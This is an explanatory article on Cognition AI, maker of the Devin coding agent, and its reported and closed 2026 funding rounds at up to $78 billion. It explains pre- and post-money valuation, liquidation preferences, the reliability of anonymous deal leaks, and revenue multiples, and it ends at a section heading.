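# Cognition's possible funding round at a $70–80 billion valuation (October 2026)

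## What is Cognition, and what does a valuation of a private company mean?

Cognition AI is a private San Francisco company whose main product is Devin, an AI coding agent that carries out software tasks over many steps, including running and testing the code. Investors valued the company at $10.2 billion in September 2025, $26 billion in May 2026 and $48 billion in September 2026. In late October, Business Insider reported offers at $70 billion to $80 billion, and on 3 December Cognition closed a round at $78 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Valued at $78 Billion in New Round*. Each of these valuations is based on the sale, or proposed sale, of a small share of the company.

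Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition. Press accounts such as Observer's *Startup Behind Goldman Sachs' First 'A.I. Employee' Valued at $10B* (2025) date the founding to 2023, but Cognition (2026) says it started in January 2024. All three founders won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, according to the French trade outlet ChannelNews. Wu, the chief executive, won three in a row, the last with a perfect score. In 2017 he co-founded Lunchclub, a networking service that used AI to match people for meetings, according to a speaker profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer. Cognition's team first worked out of a New York apartment. On 12 March 2024, in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) presented Devin, an agent with its own code editor, command line and web browser. Eighteen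 months later, in *Funding, growth, and the next frontier of AI coding agents*, Wu (2025) conceded that Devin at launch had been, for the most part, "still a very junior engineer".

Cognition's second product, a code editor with built-in AI assistance, came from its purchase of Windsurf, a rival. OpenAI had reportedly offered $3 billion for Windsurf in April 2025, but that sale never happened. In July Google hired Windsurf's founders and several researchers and took a non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. Google paid $2.4 billion, according to a CNBC report cited in VentureBeat's *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition*. Days later, on 14 July, Cognition agreed to buy the product, the intellectual property and the rest of the team. Neither side disclosed the price, and most of Windsurf's 250 employees had stayed, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant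 startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). According to Wu, the purchase more than doubled Cognition's recurring revenue, and fewer than 5% of the two companies' enterprise customers overlapped. Cognition has since renamed the editor Devin Desktop.

### How a round sets the price

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so they have no daily price. Outsiders instead use the price from the latest funding round, in which the company issues new shares and sells them to investors at one agreed price. The valuation in the headlines is that price multiplied by the number of all the company's shares, old and new.

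In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) used legal filings to reconstruct the share structure of Square, a payments company. In October 2014 Square sold 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each, raising $150 million. It then had 388 million shares, counting everything that could become a common share, including stock options set aside for employees but not yet granted. Multiplying that total by $15.46 gives $6 billion, so the financial press called Square a $6 billion company, although investors in that round had bought only a fortieth of the shares.

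Two versions of the number circulate, and the difference matters for Cognition. The pre-money valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation includes that money. Three formulas follow:

- Post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + money raised
- New investors' share of the company = money raised ÷ post-money valuation
- Rise in the share price since the last round = new pre-money valuation ÷ old post-money valuation

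Dividing the new pre-money valuation by the old post-money valuation gives the ratio of the new share price to the old one only if the company has issued no other shares between the rounds. The old post-money valuation is the old price times the number of shares that existed after the old round. The new pre-money valuation is the new price times that same number, so the share count cancels.

Cognition announced its September 2026 round in *Do it all with Devin* (2026) as "over $2B at a $48B valuation". If we round the amount raised to $2 billion and treat $48 billion as the post-money valuation, the pre-money valuation was $46 billion and the new shares made up 2 ÷ 48, or about 4.2%, of the company. Existing shareholders then owned a slightly smaller percentage, which investors call dilution, so a 10% stake became a stake of about 9.6%. A share bought in May, when the post-money valuation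 was $26 billion, was now worth 46 ÷ 26 = 1.77 times as much. Dividing 48 by 26 gives 1.85, which overstates the gain because $2 billion of the increase in valuation is the new investors' cash.

Cognition did not say whether the $48 billion valuation was pre-money or post-money. HedgeCo.Net's *Cognition Raised Over $2 Billion at a $48 Billion Valuation* (2026) calls it post-money, but that is weak evidence by itself. Cognition's habit of quoting post-money valuations is better evidence. Wu gave the $10.2 billion of September 2025 as post-money. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) gives a valuation of $26 billion, which matches the $1 billion raised at $25 billion pre-money that Latent Space's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $1B at $25B pre-money valuation* (2026) relayed from TechCrunch. Bloomberg also specified that December's $78 billion includes the money raised. If September's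 $48 billion was pre-money instead, the new investors got 4.0% and the share price rose 1.85 times.

If the valuations are post-money, the last four rounds look like this. Cognition gave most of the amounts raised as "over" a round number, so the results are approximate.

| Round | Money raised | Post-money | Pre-money | New investors' share | Share price against previous round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
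| September 2025 | $0.4bn | $10.2bn | $9.8bn | 3.9% | 2.45 times |
| May 2026 | $1bn | $26bn | $25bn | 3.8% | 2.45 times |
| September 2026 | $2bn | $48bn | $46bn | 4.2% | 1.77 times |
| December 2026 | $3bn | $78bn | $75bn | 3.8% | 1.56 times |

Between the first row and the last, the headline valuation grew 7.6 times, while the price of a single share grew at most about 6.8 times. The valuation grew more because Cognition sold new shares along the way.

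We can check the formula against actual share prices for one of these rounds. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal found a Cognition filing with the state of Delaware, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition reportedly raises nearly $500M on $9.8B valuation* (2025). The filing listed new shares at $55.20 each, against $23.10 for an earlier series, a rise of 2.39 times. The formula gives 2.45, using the $4 billion valuation from earlier that year reported in Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding* (2025). Either slight rounding in the $4 billion or the issue of about 2.5% more shares between the rounds, to employees for instance, would explain the whole difference. The $9.8 billion in SiliconANGLE's headline is $10.2 billion minus the $0.4 billion raised.

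### Why this is not a stock-market value

When a listed company is worth $48 billion, thousands of people trade its shares at roughly that price every day, and those who think the price is too high can sell. Cognition named 38 investors in its September funding round, but in deals of this kind the lead investors negotiate the price and the others accept it or stay out. Investors who think the price is absurd have no practical way to bet against it. The valuation therefore reflects the opinion, on one day, of the keenest buyers, who bought about 4% of the company.

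Some existing shares trade between rounds, but their prices are not much help in valuing the company. Nasdaq Private Market's *Cognition AI Stock* (2026), a page from a marketplace for private-company shares, showed very different prices on 10 August 2026. The marketplace's own estimate was $115.95 a share, while the last trade was at $234. The highest bid was $260.80 and the lowest offer was $188.50. On a stock exchange, those two orders would have matched almost instantly, because the buyer was willing to pay more than the seller asked. Here, a seller needs Cognition's approval and buyers must be institutions or accredited investors, so orders can sit unmatched.

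The $234 trade may have been the best of these signals. Applying the formula twice to the September 2025 price of $55.20 gives a share price of about $135 in the May round and about $239 in the September one, or somewhat less if Cognition issued other shares in the meantime. The August buyer apparently paid close to what Andreessen Horowitz, Accel and the other investors would pay a month later. But a single trade of unknown size is very weak evidence.

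Venture investors normally get preferred shares, whereas founders and employees mostly hold common shares or options on them. Preferred shares come with a right called a liquidation preference. If another company buys the business, or it closes down, preferred holders can either take their money back before common holders receive anything or convert to common shares and take their percentage of the proceeds, whichever pays more.

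Suppose, ignoring other classes of preferred shares, that the September investors in Cognition hold the simplest version of this right. They paid $2 billion for one twenty-fourth of the company. If someone later buys Cognition for $96 billion, the investors convert to common shares and collect $4 billion. At $48 billion, converting and taking the refund both yield $2 billion. At $24 billion, their stake would be worth only $1 billion if converted, so they take the $2 billion refund, leaving $1 billion less for the common shareholders. The investors lose money only if the company sells for less than $2 billion. Shares with this protection are worth more than shares without it, yet the headline valuation applies the price of the protected shares to every share.

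Gornall and Strebulaev built a model to estimate how much this inflates the total. It prices each class of share according to its own rights and adds up the results. Their simplest case is a company that raises $100 million at $1 billion post-money on plain terms: investors can take back the amount they invested if the company is sold, and must convert to common shares if it goes public. The model puts the company's fair value at $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. A tenth of the company in common shares would be worth about $78 million. The investors paid $100 million, so in effect they paid the other $22 million for the right to get their money back in a sale.

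More generous terms increase the overstatement. A right to twice the money back raises it from 30% to 94%, and a guarantee against loss in a public offering raises it to 56%. Smaller investments also increase it. If an investor puts in only $10 million at the same $1 billion valuation, the overstatement rises to 44%, because so much common stock is paid after them that they are almost certain to get their money back. With a $400 million investment, it falls to 14%.

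Square shows how large the effect can be. Its 2014 investors had the right to get their money back before all other shareholders, plus a promise of at least $18.56 a share if Square went public. The model put Square's fair value at $2.2 billion, compared with a headline valuation of $6 billion. Thirteen months later Square listed at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the offering, and it had to give the protected investors another $93 million worth of shares. The published version of the study, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), covered 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that headline valuations averaged 48% above fair value. Common shares were overvalued by 56%, and 65 of the companies fell below $1 billion once the model accounted for their share terms.

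The terms of Cognition's preferred shares are not public, so outsiders cannot calculate this properly, but plain terms are a reasonable guess. The law firm Cooley's review of venture deals, *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026), found that 95.8% of deals in the second quarter of 2026 had a refund right of exactly one times the investment. In 96.4%, investors had to choose between the refund and their percentage. Another law firm, Fenwick (2026), also described richer terms as rare. On plain terms, a block of about 4% falls between the model's 44% and 30% cases, which would put the fair value behind a $48 billion headline valuation at roughly $33 billion to $37 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because the model was calibrated on venture-backed companies of a decade ago.

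Changes in valuation between rounds are more reliable than the valuations themselves. If the terms stay much the same, the overstatement roughly cancels and the rise in the share price is real. But the comparison can be badly misleading when the terms change. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX promised new investors twice their money back and reported a valuation 36% above its previous one. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

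### Terms for the company's finances

Investors weigh a valuation against what the business earns and spends, and accounts of Cognition often use four terms to describe this. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, often one month's revenue times twelve. A company with $10 million in revenue last month has a run-rate of $120 million, regardless of what it earned the year before. The revenue multiple is the valuation divided by run-rate revenue. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. For an AI product, that cost is largely computing and fees to the companies whose models it uses.

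Run-rate revenue needs the most care of the four because no accounting standard defines how to calculate it. Cognition did not explain how it calculated the figure it reported in September, as the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3 pointed out in *Cognition alcanza una valoración de $48 mil millones*.

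## What exactly was reported in October 2026, and did it prove right?

On 28 October 2026, Katie Roof reported in Business Insider that Cognition had received investor offers at a valuation of $70 billion to $80 billion and was "seriously considering" a new funding round before the end of the year. Roof cited unnamed sources familiar with the matter, and wrote that the talks were early and the terms could change. Two days later, Dina (2026) summarised the article for The Next Web, a technology news site, in *Cognition weighs new funding round at a $70bn to $80bn valuation*, and noted that the site had not verified Roof's report.

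The report made the fairly modest claim that some investors were willing to buy shares at those prices and that Cognition was tempted. Roof did not report a signed deal. Dina's summary also omits the amount to be raised, the investors' names, and whether the range was pre-money or post-money. Without an amount, readers could not work out how much of the company the new investors would own. The missing names arguably mattered more, because an offer from a fund that can invest a billion dollars is much stronger evidence than interest from one that cannot.

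"Offer" is also imprecise. In venture deals it usually means a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding document in which an investor proposes a price, an amount and the main rights attached to the shares. If the company accepts, the investor's lawyers review its records and both sides negotiate the full contracts. Either side can usually withdraw until the contracts are signed, and the round closes once they are signed and the money has arrived. It is unclear from Dina's summary whether Cognition had term sheets or something vaguer, such as a price named by a fund's partner over the phone.

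In early 2024 Cognition raised $21 million at a valuation of $350 million and then rejected offers at $1 billion, according to Fortune (2024). By the end of March that year The Wall Street Journal was reporting talks at up to $2 billion. So offers at $70 billion to $80 billion in October 2026 did not guarantee a round at that price. Cognition might have declined them, or used them to get a better offer.

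The range was also wide, from 46% to 67% above September's $48 billion valuation. The $10 billion gap is about what investors valued the whole company at in September 2025. The web address of Roof's article contains the words "75 billion valuation", which is a small hint of a more precise number. News sites often generate an address from an early headline, so the editors may have started with $75 billion and widened it to a range, but they may equally have taken the midpoint.

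### From the offers to a closed round

The next report came on Friday 20 November, when Rebecca Torrence of Bloomberg wrote that Cognition was in talks at a $75 billion valuation and was considering raising $2 billion or more, according to Dina (2026), in *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn*. Torrence, too, cited people familiar with the matter, and reported that most of the interest came from existing backers. Some of these people said that Avenir, Accel, Lightspeed Venture Partners, Lux Capital and Bessemer Venture Partners were in talks to take part. Avenir, Accel and Lux declined to comment, while Bessemer, Lightspeed and Cognition did not respond. Reuters also asked Cognition and got no immediate answer, according to its report *Cognition in talks for new funding at $75 billion valuation*.

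On 3 December, Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a $78 billion valuation. Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures and Avenir led the round. The announcement came 36 days after Roof's article and four weeks before the end of the year.

Roof therefore got both the timing and the price range right, since December's pre-money valuation of about $75 billion and post-money valuation of $78 billion both fall within the range. The pre-money figure would be slightly less than $75 billion if "over $3 billion" means, say, $3.2 billion. Torrence's $75 billion matches it if the sources were quoting a pre-money valuation, but neither Dina nor Reuters specified which kind it was. If the sources meant a post-money valuation, Torrence's figure was slightly low. With $2 billion raised, the pre-money valuation would then have been $73 billion, and Cognition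 would have negotiated a share price about 3% higher in the last two weeks.

The size of the round changed more than the price did. At a $75 billion pre-money valuation, a $2 billion raise would have given the new investors 2.6% of the company, while the $3 billion raise gave them 3.8%. The extra $1 billion also increased the post-money valuation from $77 billion to $78 billion without changing the price per share. A larger raise can therefore explain some of the apparent increase between a leaked valuation and an announced one.

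The accuracy of the investor names is harder to judge. Avenir and Lightspeed were on Torrence's list and led the round, but the other three leaders, Founders Fund, General Catalyst and Khosla, were not on it. However, Torrence had reported only that the five firms on the list were in talks to take part, and Cognition named only the lead investors in its announcement. Accel, Lux and Bessemer may have bought shares or dropped out. The broader point about existing backers was largely accurate, since all five leaders were already investors. Cognition had listed Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Avenir and Lightspeed among its investors in September, and Khosla had invested by March 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Hits $4 Billion Valuation in Deal Led by Lonsdale’s Firm* (2025).

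The offers described in the October report still lack direct confirmation, and Cognition's announcement does not mention them. The round at a $78 billion valuation five weeks later makes it very likely that offers in roughly that range existed, but outsiders do not know how many there were, who made them, or whether anyone offered $80 billion. They also do not know whether Cognition took the highest bid. A company may well accept a slightly lower price from investors it already knows, especially if they can move quickly.

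### How earlier leaks about Cognition turned out

One accurate report could be luck, but the press had published the terms of Cognition's rounds in advance several times, so there is a small track record to check.

In July 2025 Forbes reported that Cognition was in talks to raise over $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, with Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures involved, according to The Decoder's *Cognition is seeking over $300 million in new funding*. Forbes cited five people familiar with the deal, one of whom warned that the terms could change, according to OODA Loop's *AI Coding Startup Cognition Is In Talks To Raise*. In September Cognition announced that it had raised more than $400 million at a $10.2 billion valuation, in a round led by Founders Fund. Observer and Bloomberg did not list Khosla among the participants, though neither outlet said its list was complete.

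On 23 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that Cognition was in talks to raise money at a $25 billion valuation. Bloomberg gave the amount only as "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" and named no investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cognition, creator of the AI software engineer Devin, in talks to raise* (2026). The round, led by Lux Capital, General Catalyst and 8VC, came on 27 May and raised more than $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation, as SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026) reported.

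The third leak came on 11 August, less than three months later. Bloomberg's sources expected a valuation of at least $40 billion, and one of them expected a raise of more than $1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Cognition AI Eyes $40 Billion Valuation From New Funding* (2026). Four weeks later, Cognition announced a raise of over $2 billion at a $48 billion valuation.

The table below compares the first report of each round with the outcome. As before, it treats the $48 billion valuation from September 2026 as post-money, which Cognition has not confirmed.

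| First report of talks | Valuation reported | Amount reported | Round announced | Post-money | Pre-money | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Forbes | $10bn | over $0.3bn | 8 September 2025 | $10.2bn | $9.8bn | over $0.4bn |
| 23 April 2026, Bloomberg | $25bn | hundreds of millions or more | 27 May 2026 | $26bn | $25bn | over $1bn |
| 11 August 2026, Bloomberg | at least $40bn | over $1bn | 8 September 2026 | $48bn | $46bn | over $2bn |
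| 28 October 2026, Business Insider | $70–80bn | none in October; $2bn or more on 20 November | 3 December 2026 | $78bn | $75bn | over $3bn |

All four reports led to a round, and none of the reported valuations was too high by more than a rounding error. In the first two rows, the reported figure was within 2% of the pre-money valuation and within 4% of the post-money one. April is the most useful case for interpreting November's $75 billion. The leaked $25 billion equals the pre-money valuation that Latent Space relayed from TechCrunch and is $1 billion below the figure in Cognition's announcement. In December, the gap between Bloomberg's leaked figure and the official one again equaled the amount raised. These two cases suggest, though only weakly, that Bloomberg's sources tend to quote pre-money valuations.

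The August forecast was the poorest of the four. "At least $40 billion" was technically correct, but it would also have been correct at $60 billion. A reader who took $40 billion as the likely valuation would have been $8 billion below the announced figure, or $6 billion below the pre-money valuation. The same sources put Cognition's annualised revenue close to $1 billion, a little above the almost $900 million the company reported in September.

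The reported amounts were consistently low. Cognition raised at least a third more than Forbes's figure in 2025, about twice the August figure, and 50% more than the November figure. Each leaked amount came with an "or more" or an "over", so none was strictly wrong. The most likely reason for the low figures is that a company in demand starts with a modest target and increases it as more investors ask for shares, so early sources would know the target but not the final total. Sources may also understate the amount deliberately, because a round looks more successful when it beats expectations.

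The final figures are not entirely certain either. The Wall Street Journal's August 2025 report on the Delaware filing, which also cited an unnamed source, put the amount raised at $500 million, according to PYMNTS's *Cognition Raises $500 Million to Support AI Coding Products*. Cognition's "more than $400 million" doesn't strictly contradict that figure but is hard to reconcile with it. The filing may have given a ceiling, because filings of this kind set how many shares a company may issue, which can be more than it sells. For the May 2026 round, Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Cognition, published the same $1 billion and $26 billion figures as the company. But a company's own lawyers are hardly an independent check, so the "amount raised" column rests mostly on Cognition's word.

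The March 2024 talks at up to $2 billion apparently ended at the top of that range, since Bloomberg later cited a 2024 round at $2 billion from the database PitchBook. The records for this older case are weaker, but including it would make the score five out of five.

Cognition announced its three 2026 rounds 34, 28 and 36 days after they were first reported. Roof described October's talks as early, but that round took only slightly longer than the other two. Either "early" can describe talks at many stages, or Cognition and its investors had become very quick at closing rounds, which is plausible given that this was their third of the year. For outsiders, the timing was probably the most valuable part of the October report. Anyone who had watched Cognition's valuation rise from $10.2 billion to $26 billion to $48 billion could have guessed that the next round would be well above $48 billion,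 but few would have guessed that it would come within three months.

### How much to trust an anonymous deal report

Four successes in a row are weak evidence about how reliable such leaks are in general. If only 70% of reports like these led to a round near the reported price, four out of four would still happen about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ = 0.24). At 50%, it would happen about one time in sixteen. The four reports also aren't independent tests, because they all concern one company whose revenue was growing fast in a market where investors were eager to buy, and those conditions helped every deal close. A leak about a struggling company, or about Cognition after a bad quarter, could easily turn out differently.

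The table also has a selection problem, because it includes only rounds that closed. A fair test would collect every report of talks as it came out and track whether the deal closed. Some reported deals connected to Cognition have not gone through. OpenAI's reported $3 billion purchase of Windsurf never happened, and SpaceX's reported approach to Cognition has not produced a takeover. Both were acquisitions, which are harder to complete than the sale of 4% of a company, so they would not belong in the same table. But they show that well-sourced reports about real talks can describe deals that never close.

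These reports have a good record partly because they are hardly forecasts. The people whom reporters call "familiar with the matter" may be in the negotiations. When five of them tell Forbes that a company is raising at $10 billion, they may be describing a price that the main parties have already more or less settled. The report's accuracy then depends more on how late the leak came than on anyone's foresight. October's report was somewhat different because Roof described offers under consideration and gave a range. It was more likely to be wrong, so it deserves a bit more credit for being right.

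A published number can also affect the deal. Once Bloomberg had reported "at least $40 billion" in August, every fund that wanted Cognition shares knew roughly what it had to bid, and the round closed $8 billion above that figure. The report may not have caused the increase, since the sources may have been cautious or known only the first bids. But if leaks do push up bids, comparing the reported price with the final one is not a reliable test of the report's accuracy, because the report itself affected the final price.

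Many people could benefit from pushing the reported valuation up. The company can start talks with undecided investors at a higher price, and looking successful helps it hire engineers and reassure large customers. Existing shareholders can report a higher value to the people whose money they manage. A fund with 1% of Cognition gains $50 million on paper for each extra $5 billion of valuation. Employees who want to sell some of their shares gain as well. An existing investor who is also buying in the new round has mixed incentives, because a higher price raises the value of its old shares but makes the new ones more expensive. Avenir was in this position in December, having put about $1 billion into Cognition in total, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. A fund that has yet to invest would prefer the press to report a low valuation, or none at all.

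Bloomberg usually explains, as it did in March 2025, that its sources asked for anonymity because they were discussing private information. That is a reasonable ground, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a source works for the company, a bidder or a bank that hopes to earn a fee. Nobody has shown that any source inflated the figures for Cognition, and the final valuations and amounts came in at or above the reported ones. This suggests the sources were honest, but they may still have been acting in their own interest, because accurate figures can also help a seller.

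The number of headlines is a poor guide too. By late November the $75 billion figure had appeared in Bloomberg, Reuters, The Next Web and elsewhere, but Reuters and The Next Web were both relaying Torrence's article. Only two pieces of reporting were original, Roof's and Torrence's, which came from different newsrooms three weeks apart. Torrence's article was good evidence that Roof had been broadly right, though not quite independent evidence, because the same people may have spoken to both reporters. The refusals to comment add almost no evidence, because investors normally decline to discuss a deal before it closes, whether or not the report is accurate.

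On 28 October, a careful reader could reasonably have believed that a round at a valuation above $48 billion was likely within a couple of months, probably near the reported range. The amount was still unknown, and a raise of several billion dollars would have surprised most people so soon after the last one. The report of 20 November justified more confidence because it added a specific valuation, a minimum amount and the names of five firms that other reporters could call. Even then, the deal could still fail, as any deal described as "in talks" can. Only the announcement of 3 December used the phrase "has raised", which means that the money is there or nearly so.

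## How does $70–80 billion compare with Cognition's revenue?

The offers valued Cognition at 70 to 80 times its run-rate revenue, based on the $1 billion figure that was the latest it had published by 28 October. Revenue was growing so fast that the true multiple that day was probably lower, around 60 to 69. The multiple was about 56 when the round closed in December, close to the 53 that investors had paid in May and September.

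Every run-rate figure in this table comes from Cognition. The company announced the first with its May round, as PYMNTS reported in *Cognition Raises $1 Billion to Expand AI-Powered Software Engineer* (2026), and published the other three on its own site.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Post-money valuation | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2026 | $492m | $26bn | 53 |
| 8 September 2026 | almost $900m | $48bn | 53 |
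| 25 September 2026 | $1bn | no round | – |
| 3 December 2026 | over $1.4bn | $78bn | 56 |

The rise from 53 to 56 may not be real. If "almost $900 million" meant $880 million, September's multiple was 54.5, and if "over $1.4 billion" meant $1.45 billion, December's was 53.8. Pre-money valuations give slightly lower multiples of 51, 51 and 54.

Investors had paid more per dollar of revenue a year earlier. According to Observer, Cognition's recurring revenue was $73 million in June 2025 and had more than doubled by that September, after the Windsurf purchase. Revenue was then above $146 million, so the $10.2 billion valuation was at most 70 times revenue. The run-rate rose from $37 million in May 2025 to $492 million in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* (2026), and part of that thirteenfold growth came from acquiring Windsurf.

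### What the October offers meant

Cognition published no revenue figure in October, so the run-rate on the day of Business Insider's report has to be an estimate. The simplest method assumes that revenue grew by the same percentage every day between the two nearest funding announcements:

- Growth from 8 September to 3 December: 1.4 ÷ 0.9 = 1.556 times in 86 days
- Part of that period over by 28 October: 50 ÷ 86 = 0.581
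- Estimated run-rate on 28 October: $0.9bn × 1.556^0.581 = $1.16bn
- Multiple: 70 ÷ 1.16 = 60 at the bottom of the range, and 80 ÷ 1.16 = 69 at the top

The same curve gives $982 million for 25 September, about 2% below the $1 billion mark that Cognition announced it had crossed that day. A straight line would put the late-October figure at $1.19 billion and the multiple at 59 to 67, so the choice of method makes little difference. A more important limitation is that the estimate uses December's figure, which nobody outside the company had in October.

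At $75 billion, the middle of the reported range, the multiple was about 65 in late October. It then fell because revenue rose by about a fifth in five weeks, from roughly $1.16 billion to $1.4 billion, while the final valuation of $78 billion was only slightly higher and still within the range.

The investors probably expected this. At the September multiple of 53, a $70–80 billion valuation implies revenue of $1.32 billion to $1.51 billion. On the growth path above, Cognition would have reached those levels between about 22 November and 18 December, which is when a round agreed "before the end of the year" would have closed. Bidders may therefore have applied the old multiple to the revenue they expected at closing. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers well, and bidders in such talks normally see monthly results that the public doesn't.

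In late September DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of AI models, was also reportedly seeking a valuation of about $74 billion, or about 74 times its annualised revenue of about $1 billion, according to TMTPost's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？*. These two valuations are only targets, so they don't establish a market price.

### Does a flat multiple count against a bubble?

After the September round, Dina argued in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple* (2026) that the steady multiple weakened the case for a bubble. Buyers in a bubble tend to pay more and more for each dollar of revenue, whereas Cognition's investors paid about 53 times revenue in both May and September. Dina still called that multiple extraordinary, but no more so than it had been in May.

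Between May and September, the valuation rose 85% and revenue rose 83%, so the argument is right that higher revenue, rather than greater investor enthusiasm, accounts for nearly all of the increase in valuation.

At a multiple of 53, investors are paying mostly for revenue that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the May investors wanted to triple their money in five years, which takes a return of about 25% a year. At that rate, Cognition's value would have grown from $26 billion to $28 billion in the 15 weeks to September. With revenue at $900 million, the multiple would have fallen to 31, because Cognition had already achieved some of the growth that the May price assumed. The September investors instead accepted a pre-money valuation of about $46 billion. If they wanted the same return, they expected Cognition to eventually be worth about two-thirds more than the May investors had expected.

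Lower risk could explain such a jump. The May investors may have worried that Anthropic or OpenAI would stop Cognition's growth, and another 15 weeks of fast growth made that look less likely. If a failed Cognition is worth nothing, increasing its chance of success from 30% to 50% lifts the price by two-thirds, even if investors expect a successful Cognition to be worth the same as before. If the September buyers were paying for lower risk, they still needed the growth to continue, as did the December buyers.

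Slower growth would lower the valuation because revenue would fall short of expectations and investors would pay a lower multiple of it. If Cognition's revenue grew 150% in the year after the December round, to $3.5 billion, and investors then valued it at 20 times revenue, the company would be worth $70 billion. That is less than in December, even though 150% growth would be excellent for almost any other software company.

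Revenue growth shows faint signs of slowing. Revenue grew about 19% a month between the May and September announcements and about 17% a month between September and December. Rounding could account for the whole difference, since a rise from $880 million to $1.45 billion would mean no slowdown. Even 17% a month, if it lasted, would multiply revenue by about 6.5 in a year.

The revenue itself could also be part of a bubble, even if the multiple is flat. Cognition's named customers include the AI startups Modal, Fireworks, Decagon, Mercor and Exa. If investors stopped funding companies like these, Cognition would lose some of its sales. Its named customers also include Citi, Mercedes-Benz and GE Aerospace, which don't depend on venture capital, but Cognition doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from each group.

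### What a buyer at $75 billion needs

We can also ask what has to happen for a buyer at this price to do well. Suppose an investor buys at a post-money valuation of $75 billion and wants to triple the money in five years. We assume that later share sales dilute this investor by 15%, about the effect of four more rounds of 4% each. This is fairly optimistic, since Cognition sold three rounds of roughly that size in 2026 alone. We also assume that the market values Cognition at 10 times revenue in 2031.

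- Value of the company needed: $75bn × 3 ÷ 0.85 = $265bn
- Revenue needed: $265bn ÷ 10 = $26.5bn
- Growth needed from late October's estimated $1.16bn: 26.5 ÷ 1.16 = 22.8 times
- Growth per year over five years: 22.8^(1/5) = 1.87, or 87% a year

The final multiple is the shakiest of these assumptions. The next table changes it and leaves the rest alone.

| Multiple in 2031 | Revenue needed | Growth per year |
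|---|---|---|
| 5 | $53bn | 115% |
| 10 | $26.5bn | 87% |
| 15 | $18bn | 72% |
| 20 | $13bn | 63% |
| 53 | $5bn | 34% |

The last row requires only 34% growth, but it assumes investors would pay 53 times revenue for a company growing that slowly. They pay that multiple for a company whose revenue multiplies several times a year. A multiple of 10 may also be generous if Cognition's gross margin is thin, since each dollar of revenue would then leave less profit.

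Very few companies have grown 87% a year for five years from a base above $1 billion. OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report relayed by TMTPost. That is growth of 77% a year, from a much larger base.

Cognition could also reach $26.5 billion in revenue with growth that slows each year, which is more likely than constant growth. For example, revenue could quadruple in the first year and then grow 120%, 60%, 35% and 20%. Even quadrupling would be a marked slowdown from the recent pace of 17% a month, at which Cognition would pass $26.5 billion in about 20 months. A buyer therefore has to believe in one or two more very good years followed by an ordinary slowdown rather than a collapse, but not in five exceptional years.

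Just to break even after dilution, an investor who buys in at $75 billion would need Cognition to reach a valuation of $88 billion. At 10 times revenue, that means $8.8 billion of revenue, which would require growth of 50% a year for five years. The refund right attached to preferred shares would help if the company were sold, but usually not after a public offering.

The December buyers needed slightly slower growth than this. They invested at a higher valuation, $78 billion, but run-rate revenue had risen by a larger percentage than the valuation over five weeks, to $1.4 billion. The same assumptions then require growth of 81% a year.

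### How far to trust the revenue figure

All of these calculations use Cognition's run-rate revenue figures, which are unaudited. The company has not said how it calculates those figures, but one of its announcements contains a clue.

Cognition wrote on 25 September that it had crossed $1 billion "today". A calendar month's revenue can't cross a threshold on the 25th, so the company may track a rolling period, such as the last 30 days or the last week. It could also be adding up the annual value of its contracts, a total that could pass $1 billion on the day a large customer signed. The choice of date may also just be marketing.

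The choice of period matters when revenue is growing this fast. Abhishek Srivastava of the venture firm Kae Capital suggested annualising the last 90 days of usage and also looking at customer retention, according to Financial Express' *ARR loses sheen as AI startups shift to usage-led metrics*. On the growth path above, a 90-day figure would be about 14% lower than a 30-day one. If Cognition's $1.4 billion is based on the last 30 days, using 90 days would reduce it to about $1.2 billion and raise December's multiple from 56 to about 64.

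Annualising revenue from a short period also magnifies one-off sales. If a bank paid Cognition $8 million in November for a one-off job modernising an old system, multiplying that month's revenue by twelve would add $96 million to the run-rate. An investor who simply applied a multiple of 53 would then value Cognition about $5 billion higher. Serious investors would check for such sales, but newspaper readers have no way to do so.

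Cognition's actual revenue over the past year is much smaller than its run-rate. Between 8 September and 3 December the run-rate averaged about $1.13 billion, which comes to about $267 million in sales over those 86 days. The same calculation for the earlier months, with a rough guess for the winter of 2025–26, gives about $620 million for the twelve months to 3 December. The December price was around 125 times that revenue. Any fast-growing company would have a gap like this, so it isn't a sign of dishonesty.

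OnlyCFO (2026), a corporate finance newsletter, recommends in *The "ARR" Guide for an AI World* comparing a company's annualised figure with a simple estimate of its revenue under accounting rules. A large unexplained difference is a warning sign. Extending Cognition's growth path to 31 December gives revenue of about $700 million for calendar 2026. If Cognition ever files to go public and reports, say, $450 million for that year, the run-rate figures were too high.

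### Contracts, trials and usage

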